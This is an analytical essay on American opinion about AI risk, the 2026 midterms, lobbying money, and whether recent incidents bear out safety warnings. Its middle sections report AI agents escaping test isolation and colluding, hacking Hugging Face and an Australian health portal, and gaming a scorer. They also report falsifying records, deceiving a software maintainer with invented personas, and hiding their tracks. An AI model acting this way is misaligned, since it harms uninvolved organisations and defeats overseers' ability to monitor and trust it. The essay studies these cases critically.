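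Support for slowing AI development falls as the proposal becomes more drastic. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI and 31% wanted to continue. Trump voters narrowly preferred a pause, by 44% to 40%, so more of them disagreed with the president than agreed with him. A September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is roughly Amodei's position.

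Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI but doubt that it can do so well. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults on 17–23 February, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Slightly fewer, 59%, had little or no confidence in companies. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats had become more doubtful of the government than Republicans, presumably because Trump was in charge.

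The administration's AI policy consists mostly of executive orders, but few people want the president to oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll that Penley reported, 11% chose the president for that role, compared with 28% for the technology industry, 26% for state governments and 24% for Congress.

Some of the most quoted polls come from groups with a stake in the answer. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, reports in *The AI Safety Majority* that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The wording favoured regulation, because it described the standards as keeping AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, and the no-regulation option as leaving all responsibility with users.

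In *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults by the advocacy group Demand Progress, 76% said AI companies should have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, but the question did not mention any downsides. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, also had a survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). These results deserve some suspicion, but the wording probably did not create the majority, since the AI Policy Institute's 78% is very close to Gallup's 80%.

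### How voters rate Trump on AI

In every poll on the question, more people disapproved of Trump's handling of AI than approved. In the August survey, reported in UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 23% said he had handled the issue well and 57% said poorly. The share saying poorly had risen by 7 points since March, before either Coxon's resignation or the "hoax" posts. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September with no named sponsor, found 19% approval and 52% disapproval. AP-NORC found 67% disapproval in October. A November Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 26% of registered voters approved and 56% disapproved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

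These figures do not show a clear trend after September. The pollsters asked different groups, and the share of people without an opinion varies. In the mid-September poll, 29% were not sure.

Republicans are the least sure what they think of Trump's AI policy. In that poll, 77% of them approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy. Another 18% disapproved of the policy, and 42% had no view. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans said his administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all. Among all voters, 57% said this of the administration and 54% said it of Congress.

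The parties differ much more over Trump than over AI. The row on the speed of AI in the table below comes from a survey YouGov ran with The Economist from 29 May to 1 June (YouGov, 2026).

| View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (2025) | 88% | 79% | 79% | Gallup |
| AI is advancing too quickly (May–June 2026) | 71% | 59% | 66% | YouGov |
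| Oppose a data centre in their community (August 2026) | 76% | 67% | 52% | The Conversation |
| Put safety ahead of innovation (September 2026) | 80% | 77% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
| Support stricter regulation (October 2026) | 80% | Not given | 61% | Reuters |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI (September 2026) | 4% | 15% | 40% | *Trump and AI* |

The gap between the parties may be growing. In the YouGov poll, Democrats were only 5 points more likely than Republicans to say AI is moving too fast, but in October AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans said so. Trump's posts between the two polls could have persuaded some of his supporters. But the two organisations use different methods, so one of them would have to repeat its question to show whether the gap has grown.

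Democrats have gained little trust from this. About 4 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters considered their own party the better one. An earlier NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted from 27 February to 3 March, also found the parties nearly even, with 20% choosing Republicans and 19% Democrats, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026).

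### Opposition inside Trump's coalition

The best-known opponent on the right is Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. On 15 September he and Bernie Sanders headlined the "Pro-Human Assembly", a Washington forum where speakers wanted a much stronger response to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The two men agree on little else, and Bannon does not speak for the whole MAGA movement, at least on the technology itself. In an April 2026 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 57% of Republicans who identify as MAGA viewed AI favourably, compared with 43% of all voters, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*.

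Religious opposition to AI is easier to find among leaders than in polls. Pope Leo XIV warned Silicon Valley about AI regulation, according to a video headline in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). But in the April poll, 52% of American Catholics were favourable to AI, a higher share than among voters overall.

Data centres have caused the widest split between Trump and his voters. Republicans in the UMass poll opposed having one nearby by 52% to 18%, and even the strongest MAGA supporters opposed it by 42% to 25%. In September Trump told Fox News that those who did not want data centres in their communities were "stupid people", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Favorite CNN Star Reveals His Latest Polling Disaster*. Republican candidates had more reason than Trump to listen to opponents of data centres. Greg Abbott, the governor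 of Texas, had promised to make Texas the "epicenter of AI development", but announced in 2026 that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres.

### AI in the midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Time). Poll results on how much AI influenced the vote depend on the question asked, as they do with extinction. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their congressional vote and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). The Republican polling firm Cygnal found that only 1% said AI had driven their vote, which put it last among the issues listed (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

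Both results can be right, because a voter who decides mainly on the cost of living can still hold a data centre against a candidate, and will say so if a pollster asks about it. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters' top concerns are the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

Local ballots give firmer evidence of what people wanted, though they don't show why Democrats won. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 contests, with voters approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed construction and rejecting 13 that would have helped it. However, 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), so the count makes the movement look more national than it was. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these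 votes.

Governors who became more sceptical of data centres had mixed results at the polls. In Texas, Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who dismissed his halt on permits as a pause "in name only", while Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, won. Leading the Future, a network of political groups whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started with about $100 million and supported candidates from both parties. Time reported that such pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories.

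The UMass researchers made the most careful attempt to link opposition to data centres with voting. Among opponents, 48% planned to support the Democrat for the House and 25% the Republican. The association remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But they measured intentions in August, not votes in November, and people who already disliked Trump may have come to dislike an industry he supports. Campaign groups have been less cautious. Climate Power, an environmental group, announced that its own exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026).

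A vote against a data centre is also weak evidence that people fear an AI catastrophe. Only 13% of people in the UMass survey mentioned distrust of AI or its makers when they explained their opposition, and many more mentioned water, noise and land. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters weren't angry about any one thing AI had done, but "felt like the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control".

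## Does the evidence bear out the warnings?

The evidence supports the warnings about hacking and weak oversight much better than it supports the claim that AI could kill everyone. It includes incidents in which AI systems did damage, measurements of what models can do, experts' estimates, and predictions made early enough for events to test them. Opinion polls are weaker evidence because voters can be worried about AI without being right.

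### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of secret text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

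These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that, because of faults in the test, many of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for a way to cheat. The agents soon had a shortcut to the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to disqualify any agent that used it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to get around.

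The damage was real but limited. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private collections of code and some internal data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data.

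Some of the findings fit the safety researchers' warnings closely. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and unethical, but joined anyway. Of 533 agents already using the message system when the attack began, more than 90% took part. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained entries that agents had falsified, although all of these were small trials.

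Other findings count against the more alarming interpretations. Whenever the agents explained why they wanted to falsify records, they were trying to fool the scoring program, not people. Some also ended their own runs to gather information for the others. That doesn't look like a drive to survive, but it also doesn't fit the simple picture of each agent chasing its own score. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

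Under the agreement with OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues did not examine some of the most important questions: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

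### Break-ins by other agents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company left the connection open. In the worst case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a piece of malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

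Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A model that has good reason to think it is in a simulation will naturally treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. This explains how the intrusions began better than why they continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the software would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded again that nothing was real. Only the newest model, an internal research version, stopped on its own, after it had already broken in. Anthropic finds it encouraging that the newest model behaved best, but admits that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

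Mythos 5 did worse in a British test that same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

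Mythos 5 was involved in nine of the 10 runs with misbehavior, or about one in five of its 43 runs. In Anthropic's review, the rate across all models was about one in 23,500. Much of this gap probably comes from the test conditions. AISI had opened internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, it had also mistakenly led the model to believe that no legitimate solution existed. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

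All of these agents were taking hacking tests, but models can also attack outsiders when nobody has asked them to attack anything. The best example is from Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. The statistics website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, refused it some of the information, and the agent hacked its way in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

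The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) notes that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model. The case therefore shows that an agent can turn to hacking during routine office work, but not that ordinary customers' agents would.

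In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover those two until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

In November OpenAI described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that this behaviour was a side effect of a safety measure, training models to resist malicious instructions.

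### How much human error explains

People made serious mistakes before most of these incidents. In May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the same test, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI closed the security hole that agents were using, then restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day.

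OpenAI's training may also have encouraged the behaviour. In some training runs, models got around a broken tool by exploiting their surroundings and then received a reward for completing the task. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). A genie in a story grants a wish literally and ignores what the person obviously meant.

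The mistakes are partly good news, because people can correct them. AISI is tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It also says standard security practice stopped the worst outcomes, though sometimes only narrowly.

But safety researchers' warnings did not assume that laboratories would be perfectly run. Jacob Coxon warned that companies under pressure would not be careful enough, and OpenAI's missed alarms are consistent with that. AISI made comparable mistakes despite having no product to sell, so commercial competition cannot be the whole explanation. Even careful organisations seem to have underestimated what their models would do.

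The incidents also bear on Trump's assurance that "we'll always have something to stop them". People could stop the agents, but they had to notice them first. AISI ended every run within an hour of its alarm, and OpenAI shut down its test within about a day. But OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut off the attackers, and OpenAI took another day to realise that the attackers were its own agents.

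Some incidents have probably gone undetected. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI almost twelve weeks after it happened. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but took another month to email a public mailbox, where the message went unread for about a day and a half. The rising number of disclosures could therefore mean that agents are misbehaving more often or that companies are looking harder.

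The two best-documented incidents are unlikely to have been publicity stunts, though some commentators wondered whether the incidents were meant to show off powerful products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew who was responsible, and the Australian government confirmed the Medicare breach and called it "unacceptable".

### What models can measurably do

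Incidents are useful evidence of how models behave but a poor guide to the limits of their abilities. The most important recent measurement of hacking ability is OpenAI's own. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework reserves this level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In April, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

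The rating supports Bessent and Vance, who treat hacking as the most pressing danger. It gives less support to warnings about loss of control, because a model can be excellent at hacking and still do only what its users ask. The rating and the incidents are more worrying together than separately, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face went beyond their instructions and newer models are better at hacking.

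Some evidence also suggests that AI is doing more of the work of building AI. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. The figure measures who does the work, not how quickly AI improves. The pace of progress could stay much the same if the remaining human tasks or a shortage of computing power limit it. The increase makes an intelligence explosion more plausible, but it isn't evidence that one has started.

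The evidence on biological weapons is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or ordinary internet sources. They attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

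This is better evidence than a written exam, because people can know about a procedure without being able to carry it out. But the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, and with so few successes, even a doubling of the success rate might not have shown up clearly. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant.

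The results also apply only to novices and to models from mid-2025. A trained biologist might benefit much more, having the practical skills to use the advice properly. The trial is a good reason to doubt that chatbots had made weapons easy for amateurs to make in 2025. It cannot rule out a danger from newer models or from more skilled users, such as those at the military research complex linked to one of the attempts Anthropic disclosed.

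### How far experts disagree

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that there was no immediate risk of loss of control, largely because agents still failed at long tasks. That reason has looked weaker since July, when OpenAI's agents worked together for several days. The conclusion may still be right under the report's strict definition of loss of control, since people regained control.

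Stuart Russell uses "loss of control" more loosely. He told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and that they could easily occur in financial markets too.

Surveys show the range of opinion better than quotations from well-known researchers do. In the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences answered questions in late 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so the worry is not a fringe opinion among AI researchers.

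Forecasters from outside the field were much less worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates barely moved closer.

AI experts may overestimate the importance of their own field, and superforecasters have never had a chance to check their predictions about the end of the century. But even a 0.38% chance of human extinction, or about 1 in 260, would be alarming and hard to reconcile with the word "hoax".

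Experts also disagree about timing. In June 2026 the same institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which counted AI as AGI only if it outperforms the great majority of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. If those dates are roughly right, Evan Hubinger's warning about the next ten years is probably premature. However, the institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

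### Sacks's predictions, sixteen months on

David Sacks argued in an August 2025 post that no AI company was pulling away from the others, and that has largely held. Mythos Preview was ahead of the usual trend in hacking ability in April 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon beat the trend too. Companies have continued to overtake one another with new versions, as Sacks observed at the time.

Outsiders can compare only the models they can use, so the companies' best systems could differ more than public rankings show. For example, the model that did most to carry out the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release.

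Sacks's claim that models were specialising has weakened. GPT-6 Astra made large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity at the same time, and Claude models both write software and find flaws in it. Companies sell versions for particular uses, but these are often the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were.

Nobody can test Sacks's estimate of how close open models come to closed ones, because capability has no agreed unit. An open model might score 90% as high as a closed one on an exam and still fail at the one task a hacker needs. Anthropic found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could spot the same software flaws as Fable 5, which supports Sacks's estimate, but only for that task. If he was right in general, safeguards on American models would do less to prevent misuse.

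Sacks's claim that people had to direct every AI system has weakened the most. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face or to divide the work among themselves. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and some of them delegated parts of their work in turn. People did set the final goal, a passing score, as Sacks could point out. The agents chose only the means, but that choice hurt a company that had nothing to do with the test.

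It is too early to judge Sacks's largest claims, that there would be no runaway improvement and that power would stay balanced among many systems. No single AI dominates so far. But AI's hacking abilities have been growing faster than AISI first estimated, and Anthropic is handing more of its research to Claude. One would expect both changes before runaway improvement, though they could also level off. Sacks wrote that the situation could change.

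### From a break-in to extinction

An incident is good evidence for a warning only if the incident is more likely when the warning is true than when it is false. Break-ins like the one at Hugging Face would be likely if AI posed a serious risk of extinction, but they would also be fairly likely if AI were an ordinary technology that companies had tested carelessly.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that such an attack is three times as likely if the risk of extinction is serious as it is if the risk is negligible. Someone who had thought there was a 1% chance that the risk was serious should then raise that estimate to about 3%, and someone who had started at 10% should raise it to 25%. Their estimates will still differ, because the incident does not resolve their other disagreements.

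The incidents provide evidence for some of the steps that a takeover would require. Agents got out of a closed environment, worked together without permission and tried to deceive people. To threaten humanity, AI systems would also have to:

- keep pursuing a harmful aim after people noticed and tried to stop them;
- acquire a way to kill on a huge scale, such as an engineered disease;
- withstand a response from governments and companies, which might have other AI systems on their side.

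The incidents show a small sign of the first but no sign of the other two. AISI reported that when someone publicly challenged the code Mythos 5 had submitted, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The agents were also trying to get a test score, and cheating on a test is far from planning against humanity. Safety researchers can reply that more capable systems might take the remaining steps too quickly for anyone to learn from a failed attempt. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it rests mostly on theory about future systems and only slightly on what happened in July.

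The evidence comes much closer to supporting the warning about a catastrophic cyberattack. A hostile government or criminal group would supply the motive, so the model would need only the ability, not unintended goals. OpenAI's rating of Astra suggests that models have this ability or soon will. The evidence therefore supports Vance's distinction between hacking and a *Terminator*-style takeover, but not his confidence that a takeover is "just not gonna happen".

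### Why a clean record settles little

The absence of an AI catastrophe is only weak evidence against the warnings, although it is the strongest intuitive argument against them. None occurred in the four years between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2026. The chance of four years without one would have been about 66% (0.9⁴) if the risk had been 10% a year, and about 96% if it had been 1% a year. Four safe years are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely at the lower risk.

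Even this calculation makes the clean record look more informative than it is, because it assumes the risk stays the same every year. Hubinger considers today's models fairly safe and worries about much stronger ones, so he would have expected the last four years to be quiet. The record is even weaker evidence about extinction, because people can only look back on a history in which it has not happened, however great the danger was.

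A record without a catastrophe counts against predictions with short deadlines, such as that of the former OpenAI engineer whom Cal Newport recalled. By September 2027, readers will also be able to check Dario Amodei's warning that AI agents could take over the internet within a year. But he wrote only that this could happen, so he will be able to say he was right even if it does not.

### What should change a reader's mind

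Better investigations of incidents would do more to narrow the disagreement than further argument. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to establish whether the agents in an incident would have gone on to do something worse, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's fix addresses that cause.

| Question | Reason to worry more | Reason to worry less |
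|---|---|---|
| Why do agents break the rules? | They resist being shut down even when this does not help with their task | Developers find the cause in training, and later models stop doing it |
| Where does it happen? | In public products with all their safeguards | Only in tests with safeguards switched off |
| Can people keep up? | Victims keep finding break-ins before developers do | Monitoring stops agents before they reach outsiders |
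| Can AI help amateurs build biological weapons? | A larger trial with current models finds a clear benefit | The larger trial finds little or none |
| Does AI speed up AI research? | Progress accelerates as AI does more of the work | Progress stays steady even when AI does most of it |

So far the answer to the second question is mildly reassuring. In the Hugging Face, Anthropic, AISI and Medicare cases, the agents lacked at least some of the safeguards that customers' models have. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. The answer to the third question looks worse, because developers discovered most of the break-ins late.

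A fall in reported incidents would be harder to interpret. Models might have become safer, or they might have become better at recognising when someone was watching. Researchers could tell the difference only if they kept searching for incidents as thoroughly as before and could check a model's behaviour without the model detecting it.

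## Do the warnings serve those who make them?

Much of the evidence about frontier models comes from the companies that sell them, so it matters whether those companies profit from alarm. David Sacks has argued since at least May 2025 that Anthropic does. On the All-In podcast that month, he called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" but said people were hyping them without evidence because of "an agenda", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which takes his side.

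Over the next sixteen months, Sacks said that companies wanted rules that would burden their rivals, that rich donors were paying for the alarm, and that someone had timed it for the midterm elections. Any one of these charges could be true even if the other two were false.

### Clark's essay and Sacks's answer

The best-known exchange began on 13 October 2025, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published the text of a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). Clark compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but with AI, Clark says, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He describes himself as optimistic about the technology but "deeply afraid".

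Clark's examples are more modest than his imagery. In 2016, he and Dario Amodei wrote about an AI agent that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. The agent scored more points by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly, setting itself on fire each time, and it never finished the race. Clark thinks today's language models have the same basic problem. He also said that AI had begun to write parts of the code for its successors but was not yet improving itself.

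Parts of the essay help Sacks's case. Clark writes that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to exploit fear. He also questions his opponents' motives, claiming that some people spend "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool. But his demands are mild, as he urges people to force AI companies, including his own, to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

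Sacks replied on X the next day, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan complained that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using California to make law for the whole country. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but his firm had put money into it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

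Amodei answered on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that Anthropic had praised the AI Action Plan and preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. It had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Anthropic then supported a California law, SB 53, because Amodei thought Congress was moving too slowly.

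### Rules that burden rivals

The charge of regulatory capture would be convincing if Anthropic had sought rules that it could meet cheaply and its competitors could not. SB 53 is a poor example of such rules because it makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption and had tens of thousands of start-ups as customers.

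Anthropic was also the only major AI company to back SB 53, according to Nolan. Google and OpenAI could presumably afford the paperwork just as easily, so they would have had the same reason to support the law if it had protected large companies from small ones.

Sacks has a better argument about openly released models. In August 2026, he said that government testing and approval before release would become a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the queues at an American motor vehicle office. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of his theory, Anthropic uses fear to win rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open models. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a cautious regulator might approve far fewer open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain from that even if its leaders wanted the regulator purely for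 safety.

However, the queue would hold up Anthropic's models too. A company near the front of the field usually has more to lose from a delay, because others can use the time to catch up. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* notes that a slowdown could save Anthropic billions of dollars in training costs but also let rivals narrow its lead.

An internal document showing that executives had chosen a rule for its effect on competitors would settle the matter, but Sacks did not cite one in these exchanges. The closest evidence is hearsay. Fortune reports that another participant in the August discussion had heard from "multiple people I trust" that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. If Amodei did say this, it suggests enormous ambition, but it doesn't show a plan to use regulation.

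OpenAI's conduct doesn't fit well with the theory that the leading companies are working together to bring in regulation. The company endorsed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development, but its president, Greg Brockman, has funded Leading the Future, a political group that fights candidates who favour AI regulation. Brockman later backed out of a second donation of $25 million, according to a New York Times report that Shapira cites in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

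### What the billion dollars counts

In November 2025, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded with $1 billion. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. Most of the money came from a few donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

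Weiss-Blatt's two summaries of public data came to $500 million and $883 million, according to a copy of her post in the online collection *Test Information Space*. They passed $1 billion only when she added $665 million for the Future of Life Institute. The institute therefore accounts for 43% to 57% of the total, and she does not say in the post how much of its money it had spent.

The total also covers much more than publicity. Roytburg describes it as money for efforts "to study or mitigate" existential risk, and the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map include university laboratories. The largest donor is Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It had directed $336 million to AI safety research, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). Some of that research is technical work on controlling AI systems,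 which the administration's own Action Plan recommended funding. Sacks's phrase "propaganda money" therefore does not fairly describe the whole sum.

Some of the money does pay for influence. Over a decade, donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on groups and grants meant to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). ControlAI, an advocacy group, now pays popular video creators. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on the group's own channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 in total. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that safety donors also fund the Tarbell Center, which pays the salaries of reporters it places at Bloomberg, The Guardian and other news organisations.

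To show that donors had manufactured the alarm, Sacks would need evidence that fear rises where they spend. He cited polls in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the gap is very weak evidence about the effect of donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Polls support him on jobs, so if the donors were trying to make extinction the public's main worry about AI, they have not succeeded.

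The donors also started funding work on AI risk before there was much of an AI industry to protect. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the subject seemed "really weird" when the foundation took it up about ten years ago (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

Future donations may create a different conflict of interest. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient. Future grants may depend on the value of shares in the companies Redwood examines, because those companies' founders and staff have pledged much of their wealth to charity. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports an estimate of about $370 billion in charitable assets from OpenAI and Anthropic, if both go public. It points out that if AI shares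 fell, the budget for scrutinising AI would fall too.

So safety groups could have a reason to go easy on AI companies as well as a reason to exaggerate the risks. The Hugging Face report does not look distorted in either direction, since it includes both alarming and reassuring findings.

### Money on the other side

Opponents of regulation are also well funded and have spent heavily on campaigns. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*, Silicon Valley executives and investors committed more than $100 million in 2025 to a pro-AI super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums.

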